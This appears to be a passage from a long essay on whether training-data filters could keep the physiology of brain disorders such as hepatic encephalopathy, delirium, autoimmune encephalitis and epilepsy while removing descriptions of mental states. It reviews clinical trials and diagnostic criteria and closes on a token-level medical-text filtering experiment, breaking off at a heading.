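In minimal hepatic encephalopathy, a patient seems normal in conversation but does badly on tests. Doctors often group it with grade 1 as "covert" hepatic encephalopathy. EASL estimates that 30–70% of people with cirrhosis have the covert form, depending on the tests and cut-offs used. The covert form makes driving less safe and raises the risk of an overt episode.

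In the number connection test, a patient is timed while joining scattered numbers in order. The Psychometric Hepatic Encephalopathy Score combines this with four other tasks, in which the patient joins alternating numbers and letters, matches symbols to digits, puts dots in circles and traces a winding line. Each result earns or loses points according to how far it is from the norm for healthy people of similar age and education. The total runs from +6 to −18, and researchers commonly treat −4 or lower as abnormal. In the Animal Naming Test, which needs no equipment, the patient names as many animals as possible in 60 seconds.

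EASL also accepts neurophysiological tests such as an EEG for diagnosing the covert form. This is the broad standard's best chance in hepatic encephalopathy, because a brain recording could replace pencil-and-paper tests. But the different tests often give positive results in different patients, and there is no gold standard for deciding which is right. EASL notes that the mental tests are closer to the disability that doctors want to measure. A patient with a slow EEG rhythm but normal attention might not need treatment, and nobody could identify that patient from the rhythm alone.

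The pattern of mental difficulty can also point to the cause. Covert hepatic encephalopathy usually slows movement but spares language and memory, whereas mild cognitive impairment from other causes often affects memory but not the speed of movement. The two overlap, and an older patient with cirrhosis may have both. EASL found no brain scan that proves hepatic encephalopathy, although one specialised type of MRI can detect raised glutamine, which helps distinguish hepatic encephalopathy from other conditions.

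Researchers use the same pencil tests to interpret scans. *Improved cognition after rifaximin treatment* followed 18 patients with minimal hepatic encephalopathy through six months on rifaximin, an antibiotic that stays mostly in the gut. The study compared brain connections in the 13 who responded, meaning their psychometric score rose above −4, with those in the five who didn't. A filter that removed the score would leave scans of two groups without the measure that distinguished them.

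### The rifaximin trial

The main evidence for rifaximin is a trial by Bass, Mullen and colleagues (2010), reported in *Rifaximin Treatment in Hepatic Encephalopathy*. They enrolled 299 patients with cirrhosis in the United States, Canada and Russia. Each had had at least two overt episodes of encephalopathy in the previous six months and had since recovered to a Conn score of 0 or 1. The trial randomly assigned 140 patients to take rifaximin twice a day for six months and 159 to take a placebo. About 91% of each group also took lactulose, a laxative sugar that reduces the absorption of ammonia. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting the drug. Salix, the manufacturer, paid for the trial, and its staff analysed the data.

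The main outcome measure was the time to a patient's first new episode. Bass and colleagues counted an episode in either of two situations:

- the Conn score rose from 0 or 1 to at least 2
- the Conn score rose from 0 to 1 and the flapping tremor worsened by one grade

A worse tremor alone did not count as an episode. Under this definition, 31 patients on rifaximin (22.1%) had an episode, compared with 73 on placebo (45.9%). The hazard ratio was 0.42, so at any given moment a patient on rifaximin was 58% less likely to have a first episode than one on placebo. Doctors would need to treat about four patients for six months to prevent one episode.

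The filter's effect on this result depends on how it treats the name of the disease. "Hepatic encephalopathy" contains no mental term, so even a strict filter might keep the sentence saying that rifaximin reduced episodes of it, but the filter would remove the definition of an episode. A system trained on the remaining text, which often mentions ammonia, would probably infer wrongly that an episode was a surge of ammonia.

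Ornithine phenylacetate helps the body excrete ammonia in urine. Milovanovic and colleagues report that in a mid-stage trial it lowered ammonia but did not significantly improve the main clinical outcome. An AI system that equated episodes of hepatic encephalopathy with surges of ammonia would classify this trial as a success. Ammonia still seems to matter, since the patients who improved tended to be those whose ammonia had fallen. Researchers could not have discovered either result without grading the patients' mental state.

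If the filter removed the episodes themselves, rifaximin would seem to do nothing. Side effects occurred in 80.0% of patients on rifaximin and 79.9% on placebo, and nine patients died in the first group and 11 in the second. Hospital admissions involving hepatic encephalopathy were less common on rifaximin (13.6%) than on placebo (22.6%), but they couldn't fully correct this impression, because Bass and colleagues included any stay during which an episode occurred, so this figure also relied on the Conn score. The deletion would therefore hide a large benefit of rifaximin, although it would make lecanemab look better than it is.

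The narrow standard would keep the whole trial, because the scale names symptoms such as "inappropriate behaviour" without giving examples.

### Recognising delirium

Doctors diagnose delirium from a patient's mental state, whatever the cause. *Updated nomenclature of delirium and acute encephalopathy* (Slooter, Otte and colleagues, 2020) reproduces the five DSM-5 requirements for the diagnosis. DSM-5-TR keeps all five and slightly rewords the first.

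- The patient has reduced attention and awareness.
- The change develops quickly, usually within hours or a few days, and tends to fluctuate during the day.
- Another mental ability, such as memory, language or perception, also suffers.
- An existing disorder such as dementia doesn't explain the changes better, and the patient isn't in a coma or close to one.
- There is evidence that an illness, a drug, withdrawal from a drug or a poison has directly caused the disturbance.

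Under the broad standard, delirium could be described only as a change that comes on within days, fluctuates and has a bodily cause, which describes a fever equally well.

Nurses and doctors on the ward often use the Confusion Assessment Method, which Sharon Inouye and colleagues published in 1990, to identify delirium. The method covers four features: a sudden onset with a fluctuating course, inattention, disorganised thinking and an altered level of consciousness. A patient has delirium if the first two are present along with at least one of the others. In the original study, its sensitivity against psychiatrists' diagnoses was 94–100% and its specificity was 90–95%.

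Busy staff may be much worse than trained researchers at detecting delirium. In a conference abstract in *ESICM LIVES 2016*, Numan and colleagues called bedside screening tools subjective and insensitive in daily practice. They had an interest in saying so because they were developing an EEG monitor as an alternative, but missed delirium is a real problem and a good reason to want a biological test.

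### What goes wrong in the brain?

Researchers have four main hypotheses about delirium, and more than one may be true of the same patient. One is that inflammation spreads to the brain. *Protocol for a prospective cohort study to determine the multimodal biomarkers*, the plan for a study of older hospital patients, describes how inflammatory molecules from an infection or operation might cross from the blood into the brain, set off a reaction there and injure nerve cells. It also mentions a failure of energy supply, in which the brain can't use glucose properly.

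Another hypothesis is that delirium results from a neurotransmitter imbalance, particularly too little acetylcholine and too much dopamine. It helps explain why drugs that block acetylcholine can bring on delirium. The last hypothesis is that brain regions stop working together. In a study of 49 surgical patients, van Dellen and colleagues (2014) found that EEG signals from different regions were less synchronised in those with delirium.

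A filtered text could include all four hypotheses in biological terms, but it would have to leave out how researchers chose the patients to compare, as with the serotonin scans in Parkinson's psychosis.

### Can a brain recording or a blood test replace the bedside?

In a healthy adult who is awake, much of the EEG activity at the back of the brain runs at 8–13 cycles per second, with faster rhythms at the front, according to *Bedside EEG for rapid diagnosis of delirium*. In delirium, the EEG shifts towards slow delta waves, below about four cycles per second. Van der Kooi and colleagues (2015), whose study appears in the review *Electroencephalography in delirium assessment*, measured the share of delta activity in one minute of recording from a single pair of electrodes. *Electroencephalography based delirium screening in acute supratentorial stroke* later tested DeltaScan, a commercial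 device that works on a similar principle.

| Test | Patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion Assessment Method, original study | Older patients | 94–100% | 90–95% |
| One minute of EEG, van der Kooi and colleagues | 56 surgical patients without dementia, half of them delirious | 100% | 96% |
| DeltaScan | 58 stroke patients, nine of them delirious | 44% | 71% |

If 20 of 100 patients on a ward were delirious, a test as accurate as the one in the surgical study would detect all 20 and wrongly flag about three others. A test as accurate as the one in the stroke study would detect nine and wrongly flag 23 patients without delirium.

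The stroke study had so few delirious patients that its true sensitivity could lie between 15% and 77%. There is also a good biological reason for the poor result, because a stroke can slow the brain's rhythms by itself, and so can dementia, which the surgical study excluded. Slow waves indicate that the brain is working badly, and delirium is only one possible explanation. A 2025 review, *Delirium Management in Critical Care*, still describes EEG as promising but reports that studies differ too much in their patients, recording methods and ways of diagnosing delirium to support standard recommendations.

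Blood tests for delirium are further from use. *Blood-based biomarkers and delirium in critically ill adults in the ICU*, a systematic review from 2026, found 23 studies of 26 substances related to nerve cells and their signals. Sixteen of the substances showed some association with delirium, but only six in analyses that adjusted for other differences between patients. Two of the six, S100β and neurofilament light chain, are also the strongest candidates in the 2025 review. S100β comes mainly from the brain's support cells, and neurofilament light chain leaks out of damaged nerve fibres.

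An association between groups doesn't show how many individual patients a test would classify correctly. Another 2026 review, *Inflammation and delirium in critically Ill patients*, concludes that none of the inflammatory or nerve-injury markers is specific enough to diagnose delirium on its own. Infection and surgery raise inflammatory markers whether or not the patient is confused. S100β can come from outside the brain, and markers of nerve damage may rise too late to give early warning. According to the review, future tests will probably combine several markers with clinical information, including bedside screening results.

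No marker can yet replace bedside judgement, and researchers would still have to validate a better one against it. *Investigating how electroencephalogram measures associate with delirium*, a review of EEG studies, found that 61% of them used the Confusion Assessment Method or its intensive-care version to decide who was delirious. Alzheimer's researchers could check their scans against plaques in brain tissue, but delirium has no known equivalent. If a reliable EEG test is developed, a hospital could use it without talking to the patient, but a text explaining why the test is trustworthy would have to mention attention, which the bedside assessments test.

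### Does "acute encephalopathy" give the filter its line?

Slooter and colleagues propose a distinction that seems well suited to a physiology-only filter. They convened experts from neurology, psychiatry, intensive care and other fields, and ten medical societies endorsed the result. "Acute encephalopathy" would refer to a disease process in the brain that develops in less than four weeks, usually within hours or days, and "delirium" to the clinical state that this process can produce. A milder process may cause only some features of delirium, and a severe one may cause coma. The panel advises against using "acute encephalopathy" for anything a doctor observes at the bedside.

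A developer might therefore try keeping articles on encephalopathy and deleting those on delirium. The literature is already divided in a way that would make this easy. Slooter and colleagues took 100 random articles with "encephalopathy" in the title and found the word "delirium" in only one. Of 100 articles with "delirium" in the title, two mentioned encephalopathy. Nearly 99% of citations in the two literatures were to articles with the same term in the title. (Some of the encephalopathy articles were about long-term conditions, which may account for part of the gap.)

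But the choice between the two words mostly reflects the writer's specialty. Neurologists and general physicians tend to write "encephalopathy", while psychiatrists, geriatricians and intensive-care doctors tend to write "delirium". Filtering by title would delete the reviews of EEG and blood markers described above, because they all have "delirium" in their titles. It would keep the rifaximin trial, even though that trial's scale includes euphoria, anxiety and bizarre behaviour.

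Payment also affects whether hospitals record delirium or encephalopathy. Franks, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *Inpatient Diagnosis of Delirium and Encephalopathy*, counted diagnoses among insured hospital patients in the United States from 2011 to 2018 and found 10,418 patients with delirium and 87,393 with encephalopathy. They note that the agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, had recently given delirium a lower severity rating than encephalopathy. The choice between these scientific-looking labels therefore partly reflects how hospitals are paid, as with dementia's place in ICD-11.

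If every author adopted the new terms, as *Management of severe acute encephalopathy in the ICU*, a French consensus statement from 2025, has done, a filter might be able to keep sentences about the process and remove sentences about the state. Jack and colleagues draw a similar distinction between Alzheimer's disease and the illness it causes, but they could do so because they had tests for amyloid and tau. The definition of acute encephalopathy identifies the process by how quickly it develops and by the delirium or coma it causes, and names no protein, blood level or EEG pattern.

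Hepatic encephalopathy comes closer to having a process that doctors can identify independently, since they can measure ammonia and find blood vessels that bypass the liver. But EASL warns against using "acute encephalopathy" as another name for the condition. A patient with liver failure may be confused because of an infection, a bleed in the brain or low blood sugar, and each needs different treatment. If the patient is still confused after the liver treatment, it has failed and the doctor has to look for another cause.

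## Can autoimmune encephalitis and epilepsy be described by antibodies and brain recordings alone?

Doctors can look for the disease process in autoimmune encephalitis and epilepsy without asking the patient anything, which they can't yet do for delirium. In the best-understood form of autoimmune encephalitis, a laboratory can find the responsible antibody in the spinal fluid. In epilepsy, electrodes can often record the abnormal discharge during a seizure. Both disorders therefore seem well suited to a purely biological description.

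### From antibody to symptom

The woman in the invented case who taped over her sockets has anti-NMDA-receptor encephalitis. NMDA receptors are channels on nerve cells that open in response to the chemical messenger glutamate, and they play a key part in learning and memory. The neurologist Josep Dalmau and his colleagues identified the illness in 2007. Looking back in *A human antibody alters memory and behavior* (2015), he described the idea that an antibody could directly cause psychosis as novel.

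Dalmau, Gleichman and colleagues (2008), in *Anti-NMDA-receptor encephalitis*, tested the idea on rat nerve cells in a dish, adding spinal fluid from patients to some and from people without the illness to others. After three or seven days, the cells given patients' fluid had fewer clusters of NMDA receptors at their synapses, the junctions where nerve cells signal to each other. When cells got patients' fluid for three days and then control fluid for four, their clusters returned to normal. The antibodies didn't kill the cells or reduce another protein at the same synapses. A selective, reversible loss of receptors fits an illness from which most patients recover.

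The usual explanation is that an antibody links two receptors by binding to both, and the cell then draws them inside. With fewer receptors left on the surface, glutamate produces a weaker signal. De Bruijn and colleagues, in a primer for Nature Reviews, add that the antibodies also reduce how well the channels work.

A filter applying the broad standard would keep nearly all of this, but it would remove the evidence that ketamine and phencyclidine, which block the same receptor, can cause psychosis in people without these antibodies. A reader would still know that the receptors disappear, but would have less reason to think that their loss explains the symptoms.

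Dalmau and colleagues also described 100 patients, 91 of them female, with a median age of 23. Psychiatrists were the first specialists to see 77 of them, for symptoms such as anxiety, agitation, paranoid thoughts and hallucinations. Neurologists first saw the other 23, who had memory loss or seizures, sometimes with psychiatric symptoms. Most patients soon developed signs that a strict filter would allow, including seizures in 76, abnormal movements in 86 and weak breathing in 66.

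Spinal fluid was abnormal in 95 patients. All 92 patients who had extensive EEG monitoring had abnormal recordings, but most showed only slow or disorganised activity, which also occurs in delirium. MRI scans were abnormal in only 55 patients, and the abnormalities did not correlate significantly with symptoms.

In *Case-series of patients treated with anti-NMDAR encephalitis at Semmelweis University*, Herman, Réthelyi and colleagues (2024) put the share of patients who start in psychiatry lower, at almost half. They also warn that some patients never develop neurological symptoms. A doctor who ignored the psychosis in those patients would have little reason to test for the antibody.

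Antibody levels partly track the course of the illness. In Dalmau and colleagues' series, blood levels fell in patients who improved and stayed high in those who didn't. But the researchers counted patients as fully recovered only if they returned to work and scored at least 29 out of 30 on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of memory, attention and language. Of the 75 patients who recovered or had only mild deficits, 64 still had problems such as poor attention, poor planning, impulsivity or disinhibition after leaving hospital. An antibody level can't show which patients have these problems, and the antibodies often remain detectable after recovery.

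### Does a mouse's memory count as mental content?

Cultured cells can show receptor loss but not symptoms such as memory loss. To test whether the antibodies cause symptoms, Planagumà, Leypoldt and colleagues (2014), in *Human N-methyl D-aspartate receptor antibodies alter memory and behaviour in mice*, implanted pumps that delivered either patients' spinal fluid or control spinal fluid into the brains of mice for 14 days.

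One memory test relied on the tendency of mice to explore new things. A mouse that remembers an object usually spends more time with an unfamiliar one. Other tests measured how much a mouse preferred sugar water to plain water, and how long it stayed still when hung by the tail or placed in water it couldn't escape. Researchers treat a weaker preference for sugar as a sign of reduced pleasure, and often treat stillness as resembling depression.

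Mice given patients' fluid did progressively worse on memory tests and showed the mood-like changes. Planagumà and colleagues found that memory was worst on day 18, four days after the infusion ended, when the hippocampus also had the fewest NMDA receptors. The symptoms resolved over the next week as receptor levels recovered. The mice did not become more anxious or aggressive, and they moved around normally.

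A filter would remove these results if it counted animal behaviour as mental content. The raw measurements are physical, such as seconds spent near an object or the amount of sugar water drunk. An editor could keep "treated mice spent less time with the new object" and delete "memory". But researchers measured those seconds because they indicate memory, and without that explanation the result looks trivial. If the broad standard removes memory scores for people, there is no obvious reason to keep the same kind of score for mice.

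The narrow standard would keep the scores and the symptom names. Safety is a weak reason to remove them, since a system could learn almost nothing about how to persuade or deceive a person from a mouse's exploration time. The standard would remove a claim that a mouse stopped swimming because it had given up hope. Some researchers instead think the mouse has learned that floating saves energy, and an account of the experiment doesn't need either explanation.

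Some experiments have purely physical outcomes, which a supporter of the broad standard might prefer. *In vivo effects of antibodies from patients with anti-NMDA receptor encephalitis* reports that infusing patients' spinal fluid or purified antibodies into rats raised glutamate outside the cells from about 2.5 to 10.9 micromoles per litre. Wright, Hashemi and colleagues (2015) used wireless EEG transmitters to show that patients' antibodies made mice more prone to seizures (*Epileptogenic effects of NMDAR antibodies in a passive transfer mouse model*).

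But physical measures don't always agree with one another or with behaviour. Wright and colleagues found a difference in seizures between treated mice and controls, but no difference in the total number of NMDA receptors. In *D-Serine May Ameliorate Hippocampal Synaptic Plasticity Impairment*, a single injection of patients' antibodies impaired the ability of synapses to strengthen or weaken, yet the mice showed no significant change on tests of anxiety or memory. *Chronic presence of blood circulating anti-NMDAR1 autoantibodies impairs cognitive function in mice* describes mice that travelled as far as controls but did much worse at alternating between the arms of a maze. A system given only the distances would have missed this impairment.

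This matters for developing treatments because a drug that restored receptors but not memory would be much less promising. *Ephrin-B2 prevents N-methyl-D-aspartate receptor antibody effects on memory and neuroplasticity* tested a possible treatment in 122 mice and measured memory as well as receptors and synapses.

Mouse behaviour is still an incomplete substitute for human symptoms. *In vivo Mechanisms of Antibody-Mediated Neurological Disorders* notes that none of the infusion models had reproduced the often striking movement disorders, and that mice in one model showed memory loss in a water maze but not in the object test. Mice also cannot report hallucinations, so researchers still need human patients to describe them.

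### What comes before the antibody test?

Most doctors diagnose autoimmune encephalitis using criteria that an international panel published in 2016 in *A clinical approach to diagnosis of autoimmune encephalitis* (Graus, Titulaer and colleagues). The panel left antibodies out of the early steps because many hospitals can't run the tests, results can take several weeks, and early treatment appears to improve recovery. The tests can also miss an autoimmune cause or come back positive in patients who don't have the disease.

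For "possible" autoimmune encephalitis, a patient must meet three requirements:

- short-term memory loss, altered mental status or psychiatric symptoms, progressing over less than three months
- a new sign of damage to a particular part of the nervous system, unexplained seizures, extra white cells in the spinal fluid, or an MRI scan that suggests encephalitis
- no better explanation after reasonable checks

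Every option in the first requirement is mental, including "altered mental status". *Autoimmune encephalitis in children and adolescents* defines that term as a changed level of consciousness, lethargy or a change of personality. A broad filter would therefore remove the requirement.

The criteria for anti-NMDA-receptor encephalitis use six groups of symptoms: abnormal behaviour or cognition, disturbed speech, seizures, abnormal movements or postures, reduced consciousness, and failures of automatic functions such as heart rate or breathing. The table compares the main diagnostic levels.

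| Diagnosis | Is a mental description necessary? | Is a positive antibody test necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Possible autoimmune encephalitis | Yes | No |
| Probable anti-NMDA-receptor encephalitis | Usually; four of the six groups, or three with a teratoma | No |
| Definite anti-NMDA-receptor encephalitis | No; any one group is enough, including seizures | Yes |
| Definite limbic encephalitis (inflammation centred on memory and emotion areas) | No; seizures can take the place of mental symptoms | No, if both temporal lobes show the typical MRI changes |
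| Probable autoimmune encephalitis without known antibodies | Yes | No; tests must be negative |

The broad standard keeps a usable definition of definite anti-NMDA-receptor encephalitis but removes the usual reason to suspect it. A filtered system could sometimes reach the "probable" diagnosis from seizures, abnormal movements, unstable heart rate and mutism, if the filter treated mutism as physical. But psychiatric symptoms usually come first in teenagers and adults, so the system would have to wait while the patient got worse. When mental symptoms were included, 425 of 532 patients met the probable criteria within a month of falling ill.

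The mental requirement can exclude many patients who meet the physical one. *Encephalitis lethargica* applied the 2016 criteria to case notes from an epidemic illness of the early twentieth century. Of roughly 614 patients, 99.5% met the requirement for a physical sign, but only 45.3% met the requirement for memory loss, altered mental status or psychiatric symptoms. Nobody can check whether the mental requirement picked out the right patients, because doctors at the time had no antibody tests.

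Mental symptoms alone would be an even worse guide. *Autoimmune Encephalitis Misdiagnosis in Adults* examined 107 people wrongly diagnosed with the disease. Of these, 39% had recent-onset psychiatric symptoms and 40% had altered mental status, but only 18% of those scanned had MRI features that suggested encephalitis. Because 72% did not meet the criteria for possible autoimmune encephalitis, applying the full criteria would have prevented most of the errors.

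Hospitals could not avoid mental descriptions by testing everyone for antibodies, because nearly all the positive results would be false. De Bruijn and colleagues estimate that 0.5 to 1 in 100,000 adults develop autoimmune encephalitis each year. If a blood test never missed a case and wrongly flagged only 1% of healthy people, testing 100,000 adults over a year would find at most one new patient and wrongly flag about 1,000 others. Testing spinal fluid is more reliable, but few healthy people would agree to a needle in the lower back. Doctors get useful results from the test because they first select people who are likely to have the disease, largely by noticing changes in the mind.

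No general revision seems to have replaced the 2016 criteria. *Approach and overview of autoimmune encephalitis* repeats them, as does a 2026 case report, *Comorbidity Between Anti-GAD65 Autoimmune Encephalitis and Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia*.

The selection problem is harder for psychiatrists, because most patients with psychosis don't have encephalitis. *Autoimmune encephalitis as a differential diagnosis of schizophreniform psychosis* discusses how far doctors should go in testing them. In 2020 an international group led by the psychiatrist Thomas Pollak proposed separate criteria for "autoimmune psychosis". A patient must have psychotic symptoms that developed in less than three months and at least one warning sign, such as a tumour, seizures, catatonia, unusually severe cognitive problems or a bad reaction to antipsychotic drugs. Abnormal spinal fluid, scans or EEGs make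 the diagnosis more likely, and antibodies in the spinal fluid can make it definite. Even a definite diagnosis requires psychosis, unlike a definite diagnosis of anti-NMDA-receptor encephalitis, so the broad standard would delete the whole category.

### Sorting seizures by consciousness

Although a seizure is an electrical event, the International League Against Epilepsy, the main professional body in the field, classifies some seizures partly by the patient's state of mind. *Updated classification of epileptic seizures* (Beniczky, Trinka and colleagues, 2025) divides seizures into 21 types within four main classes: focal (starting in networks on one side of the brain), generalised (involving both sides from early on), unknown whether focal or generalised, and unclassified. It further divides focal seizures and those of unknown origin by whether consciousness is preserved or impaired.

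The test of consciousness during a seizure has two parts. The patient must respond to both spoken questions and requests to move during the seizure, and must later recall what happened. A nurse might give the patient a word to remember and ask her to raise an arm. Failing either part counts as impaired consciousness, although doctors must allow for patients who understand but can't speak or move.

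The previous classification, from 2017, used "awareness" instead, judged by recall alone. Beniczky and colleagues changed the term partly because "awareness" is hard to translate into Spanish, French, Portuguese and German, and partly because doctors often can't assess recall in children under about four or five. Specialists argued at length over even this fairly simple mental category.

The League separates "classifiers", which define the types of seizure, from "descriptors", which add detail. A classifier must reflect a biological class and directly affect treatment. By treating consciousness as a classifier, the League counted it as biological, which a broad filter would not do.

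Removing it would do limited damage, however. If a doctor can't establish the state of consciousness, the rules call the event a "focal seizure". *Implementing the ILAE 2025 seizure taxonomy in medical software* makes unknown consciousness the default. A filtered system could therefore use the four main classes and apply the default to every focal seizure. It would lose a practically important distinction, since a person who stops responding for a minute while driving or cooking may be in more danger than one who only feels a tingling hand.

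The loss would be more serious for seizures that consist mainly of an experience. The new classification describes seizures as having or lacking observable manifestations. A sudden rush of dread or strong déjà vu may produce nothing others can see. The scalp EEG may also be normal, because electrodes on the skin often miss small discharges deep in the temporal lobe. The patient's report can then be the only sign of the seizure. The classification also excludes events that appear only on an EEG.

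The narrow standard would keep all of this, including the tests of recall and response.

### When the recording and the patient disagree

Some of the most important behavioural changes happen between seizures, when the EEG may not reflect them well. Psychosis after seizures affects roughly 2% of people with epilepsy. It usually follows a cluster of seizures, often after the patient has seemed normal for hours or days. The delusions, hallucinations or extreme mood changes can last from a day to several weeks. Researchers have proposed that the brain's mechanisms for stopping seizures leave some networks disturbed, or that abnormal activity continues too deep in the brain for scalp electrodes to detect. Each explanation could be right for some patients.

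A system trained only on the recordings might classify a patient as recovered during the normal interval, and it could not describe the psychosis that followed. Seizure timing could still help predict who was at risk, but only after someone had linked it to psychosis.

Mood changes are much more common. An estimated fifth to a quarter of people with epilepsy have depression. Some psychiatrists describe an "interictal dysphoric disorder" ("interictal" means between seizures), in which irritability, low mood, anxiety and brief elation come and go over hours or days. Others doubt that it differs enough from ordinary depression and anxiety to need its own name.

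Depression can begin before the first seizure, which suggests that depression and epilepsy sometimes share a cause. Proposed mechanisms include changes in serotonin and damage to the temporal lobes. But living with epilepsy can also make people depressed. Someone may avoid her friends because she is afraid of having a seizure in front of them, and an EEG won't show that fear. The narrow standard would keep the rate of depression and the serotonin hypothesis but remove this explanation, which is part of what a doctor needs to know.

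In the 1950s the Swiss epileptologist Heinrich Landolt described patients whose EEGs became normal, or nearly so, while they were psychotic. He called this forced normalisation. Some patients alternate between periods when they have seizures but think clearly and periods when they have no seizures but are psychotic, depressed or severely anxious. The phenomenon is rare, and estimates of its frequency depend on how strictly doctors define it. Its cause is unknown. Possible explanations include continuing discharges that the electrodes don't detect, excessive inhibition as the brain suppresses seizures, and effects of anti-seizure drugs.

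Forced normalisation is a particularly bad case for the broad standard. A man might have ten seizures in March, then start a new drug and have none in April. His April recording is normal, but he now believes that his brother has poisoned the water. In a physiology-only record, April would look like a success. Gantenerumab and ornithine phenylacetate also improved a biological measure without a clear clinical benefit, but in forced normalisation the patient becomes seriously ill as the measure improves.

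Levetiracetam, a widely used anti-seizure drug, can cause a more common version of the same mismatch. According to its US prescribing information, about 13% of adults taking it in trials had behavioural symptoms such as irritability, aggression or anxiety, compared with 6% on placebo. The figures for children aged 4 to 16 were about 38% and 19%. The drug binds to SV2A, a protein in the packets that nerve cells use to release chemical messengers. Nobody knows exactly why this makes some patients irritable, though people with a history of psychiatric illness seem to be at higher risk.

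Under the broad standard, a trial report could show that levetiracetam reduced seizures but would omit side effects that are a common reason for stopping the drug. The narrow standard would keep them.

### The disputed epileptic personality

Families and doctors can usually recognise psychosis and irritability. In the 1970s the American neurologist Norman Geschwind made a more controversial claim about lasting changes in people with temporal lobe epilepsy. He and Stephen Waxman described patients who wrote at great length, became intensely interested in religion or morality, lost interest in sex and found it hard to end conversations. One proposed explanation was that repeated seizures strengthen connections between the senses and the emotional parts of the brain, making ordinary events seem unusually meaningful.

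In 1977 David Bear and Paul Fedio published a questionnaire covering 18 such traits and reported that it separated people with temporal lobe epilepsy from healthy people and patients with muscle or nerve diseases. Critics then gave similar questionnaires to people with psychiatric illness or other kinds of epilepsy and often found no clear difference between them and people with temporal lobe epilepsy. The questions may have detected general psychological distress. Selection bias may also have misled Geschwind, since specialist hospitals see the most severe and unusual cases. The idea of an "epileptic personality" has long harmed people's reputations, which gives doctors another reason to demand good evidence.

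Some neurologists still think a small group of patients fits Geschwind's description, but most people with temporal lobe epilepsy do not. A broad filter would remove both the claim and the evidence against it. This would do little harm if the claim is wrong. But if a few patients do have the syndrome, researchers would need personality measures to find them.

The narrow standard is hard to apply here too, because "intense interest in religion", like "contamination fear", is a symptom name that includes what the mental state is about. The filter could keep the trait and remove the case history that explains it, as it could with the anecdotes about frontotemporal dementia.

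### Functional seizures

Functional seizures look like epileptic seizures and are also involuntary, but they occur without epileptic activity in the brain. About a fifth to a third of patients admitted to specialist epilepsy centres for video and EEG monitoring turn out to have them, and some of these patients also have epilepsy.

The best test is to record a typical attack on video and EEG at the same time. But a normal EEG isn't conclusive, as three invented patients show.

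| Patient during the attack | Scalp EEG | What helps to identify the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Shakes for ten minutes with his eyes closed, stopping and starting | No epileptic activity | The pattern of movement suggests a functional seizure |
| Feels the same dread for 30 seconds each time and then smacks her lips | No epileptic activity | The brief, repeated pattern suggests a focal seizure too deep to record |
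| Feels terror in a crowded lift, breathes fast and has tingling fingers | No epileptic activity | The setting, the thoughts and the course of the fear suggest a panic attack |

A broad filter would keep the shaking, closed eyes, lip-smacking and fast breathing, so the system would have more than three identical EEGs. Doctors rely on such signs and try to make a positive diagnosis of functional seizures instead of using the term for anything unexplained. But the filter would remove the dread, the terror and the circumstances. If the second woman had no lip-smacking, the system could not tell her focal seizures from brief panic, or perhaps from nothing at all.

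The mistake can lead to harmful treatment. Anti-seizure drugs don't treat functional seizures, and patients sometimes take them for years before getting the right diagnosis. The main alternative is psychological therapy. A British trial published in 2020 assigned 368 adults to standard care with or without cognitive behavioural therapy. After 12 months the therapy group didn't have significantly fewer seizures per month, but it did better on several other measures, including how much the seizures interfered with daily life. As with the psychosocial therapy in the pimavanserin trial, the narrow standard would keep the results but remove the therapy's instructions, which explain how fear and avoidance maintain the attacks and how a therapist can change both.

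Behavioural signs can mislead doctors as well. Someone in a functional seizure may not react to a painful stimulus and may squeeze their eyes shut when a doctor tries to open them. Dalmau and colleagues saw the same combination in patients with anti-NMDA-receptor encephalitis, and finding the antibodies required a laboratory test.

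## What have filtering experiments shown about drawing so fine a line?

A careful editor could probably apply the narrow standard to one case report in an afternoon. A training corpus contains billions of words, so a program has to do the filtering, and it will make mistakes that an editor wouldn't. Researchers have built such programs to remove text about medicine and about biology relevant to weapons. They then trained models on the remaining text and tested them, so their results show how filtering affects the model as well as the training text.

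### Labelling single words

To remove medical content token by token, Rathi and Radford needed example text with every medical token marked. Marking the tokens by hand would have taken far too long, so they got the labels from the internal workings of another language model.

A sparse autoencoder is a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to a particular kind of text. Rathi and Radford took one built for Gemma 2, a Google model. They had one AI model describe each feature in words and another pick out the medical ones, which left 600. They then labelled tokens in two steps:

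- A token counted as medical if at least two of the 600 features responded to it very strongly.
- A token next to a medical one also counted if at least one feature responded to it at all. They repeated this step until no more labels changed.

The second step lets a label spread across a phrase, so that the whole instruction "insert the catheter" can be labelled and not just the last word. A physiology-only filter would need this ability to handle the sentence about the taped sockets. But the label could spread across that sentence only if some feature responded to the link between the belief and the action, and "sockets" and "tape" may be too ordinary to trigger such a feature.

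Rathi and Radford used this procedure on only a sample of the corpus, because labeling all of it this way would have taken too much compute. They then trained a small classifier to reproduce the labels. The classifier uses the text on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term. Its labels differed from the autoencoder's on about 11% of tokens.

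Errors of this size matter, because when Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. They found that a poor classifier can still work if it flags far more text than it needs to. It then removes nearly all of the medical text and much of everything else, but a large enough model can learn the other subjects from what remains. That approach looks doubtful for border disorders. Cell biology has plenty of text to spare, but a filter that deleted most of what people have written about Parkinson's psychosis might not leave enough to learn from.

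More encouragingly, classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or even documents did only slightly worse than those trained on token labels. Sentences that a doctor had marked as mental or physical might therefore be good enough training examples, if doctors could agree on the marks.

### Masking and removal

Under masking, the model still reads the flagged tokens but isn't trained to predict them. Under removal, the filter also replaces each flagged token with a marker for hidden text, so the model never sees the original token.

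Suppose a filter flags "confusion" in "her confusion cleared as the antibody level fell". Under masking, the model is never trained to produce the word, but the word stays in its input and can help it predict what comes next. The model could learn from many such sentences that confusion clears when antibody levels fall. Rathi and Radford recognise that masking may let a model form some understanding of the flagged words. Removal prevents this but makes the rest of the sentence harder to follow.

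Word order also matters. If the belief were masked in "she believed that the sockets held microphones, so she taped over them", the model would still read it and be trained to predict the taping, which is the lesson about motives that the narrow standard is meant to withhold. Masking the action instead would work better, because training would then ignore the model's prediction of what she did.

Masking does seem to leave a model with more medical knowledge than removal does. Rathi and Radford trained their largest filtered models further on medical text until they matched an unfiltered model. By their figures, the model trained with removal needed about four times as much of this text as the one trained with masking.

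### What the models lost

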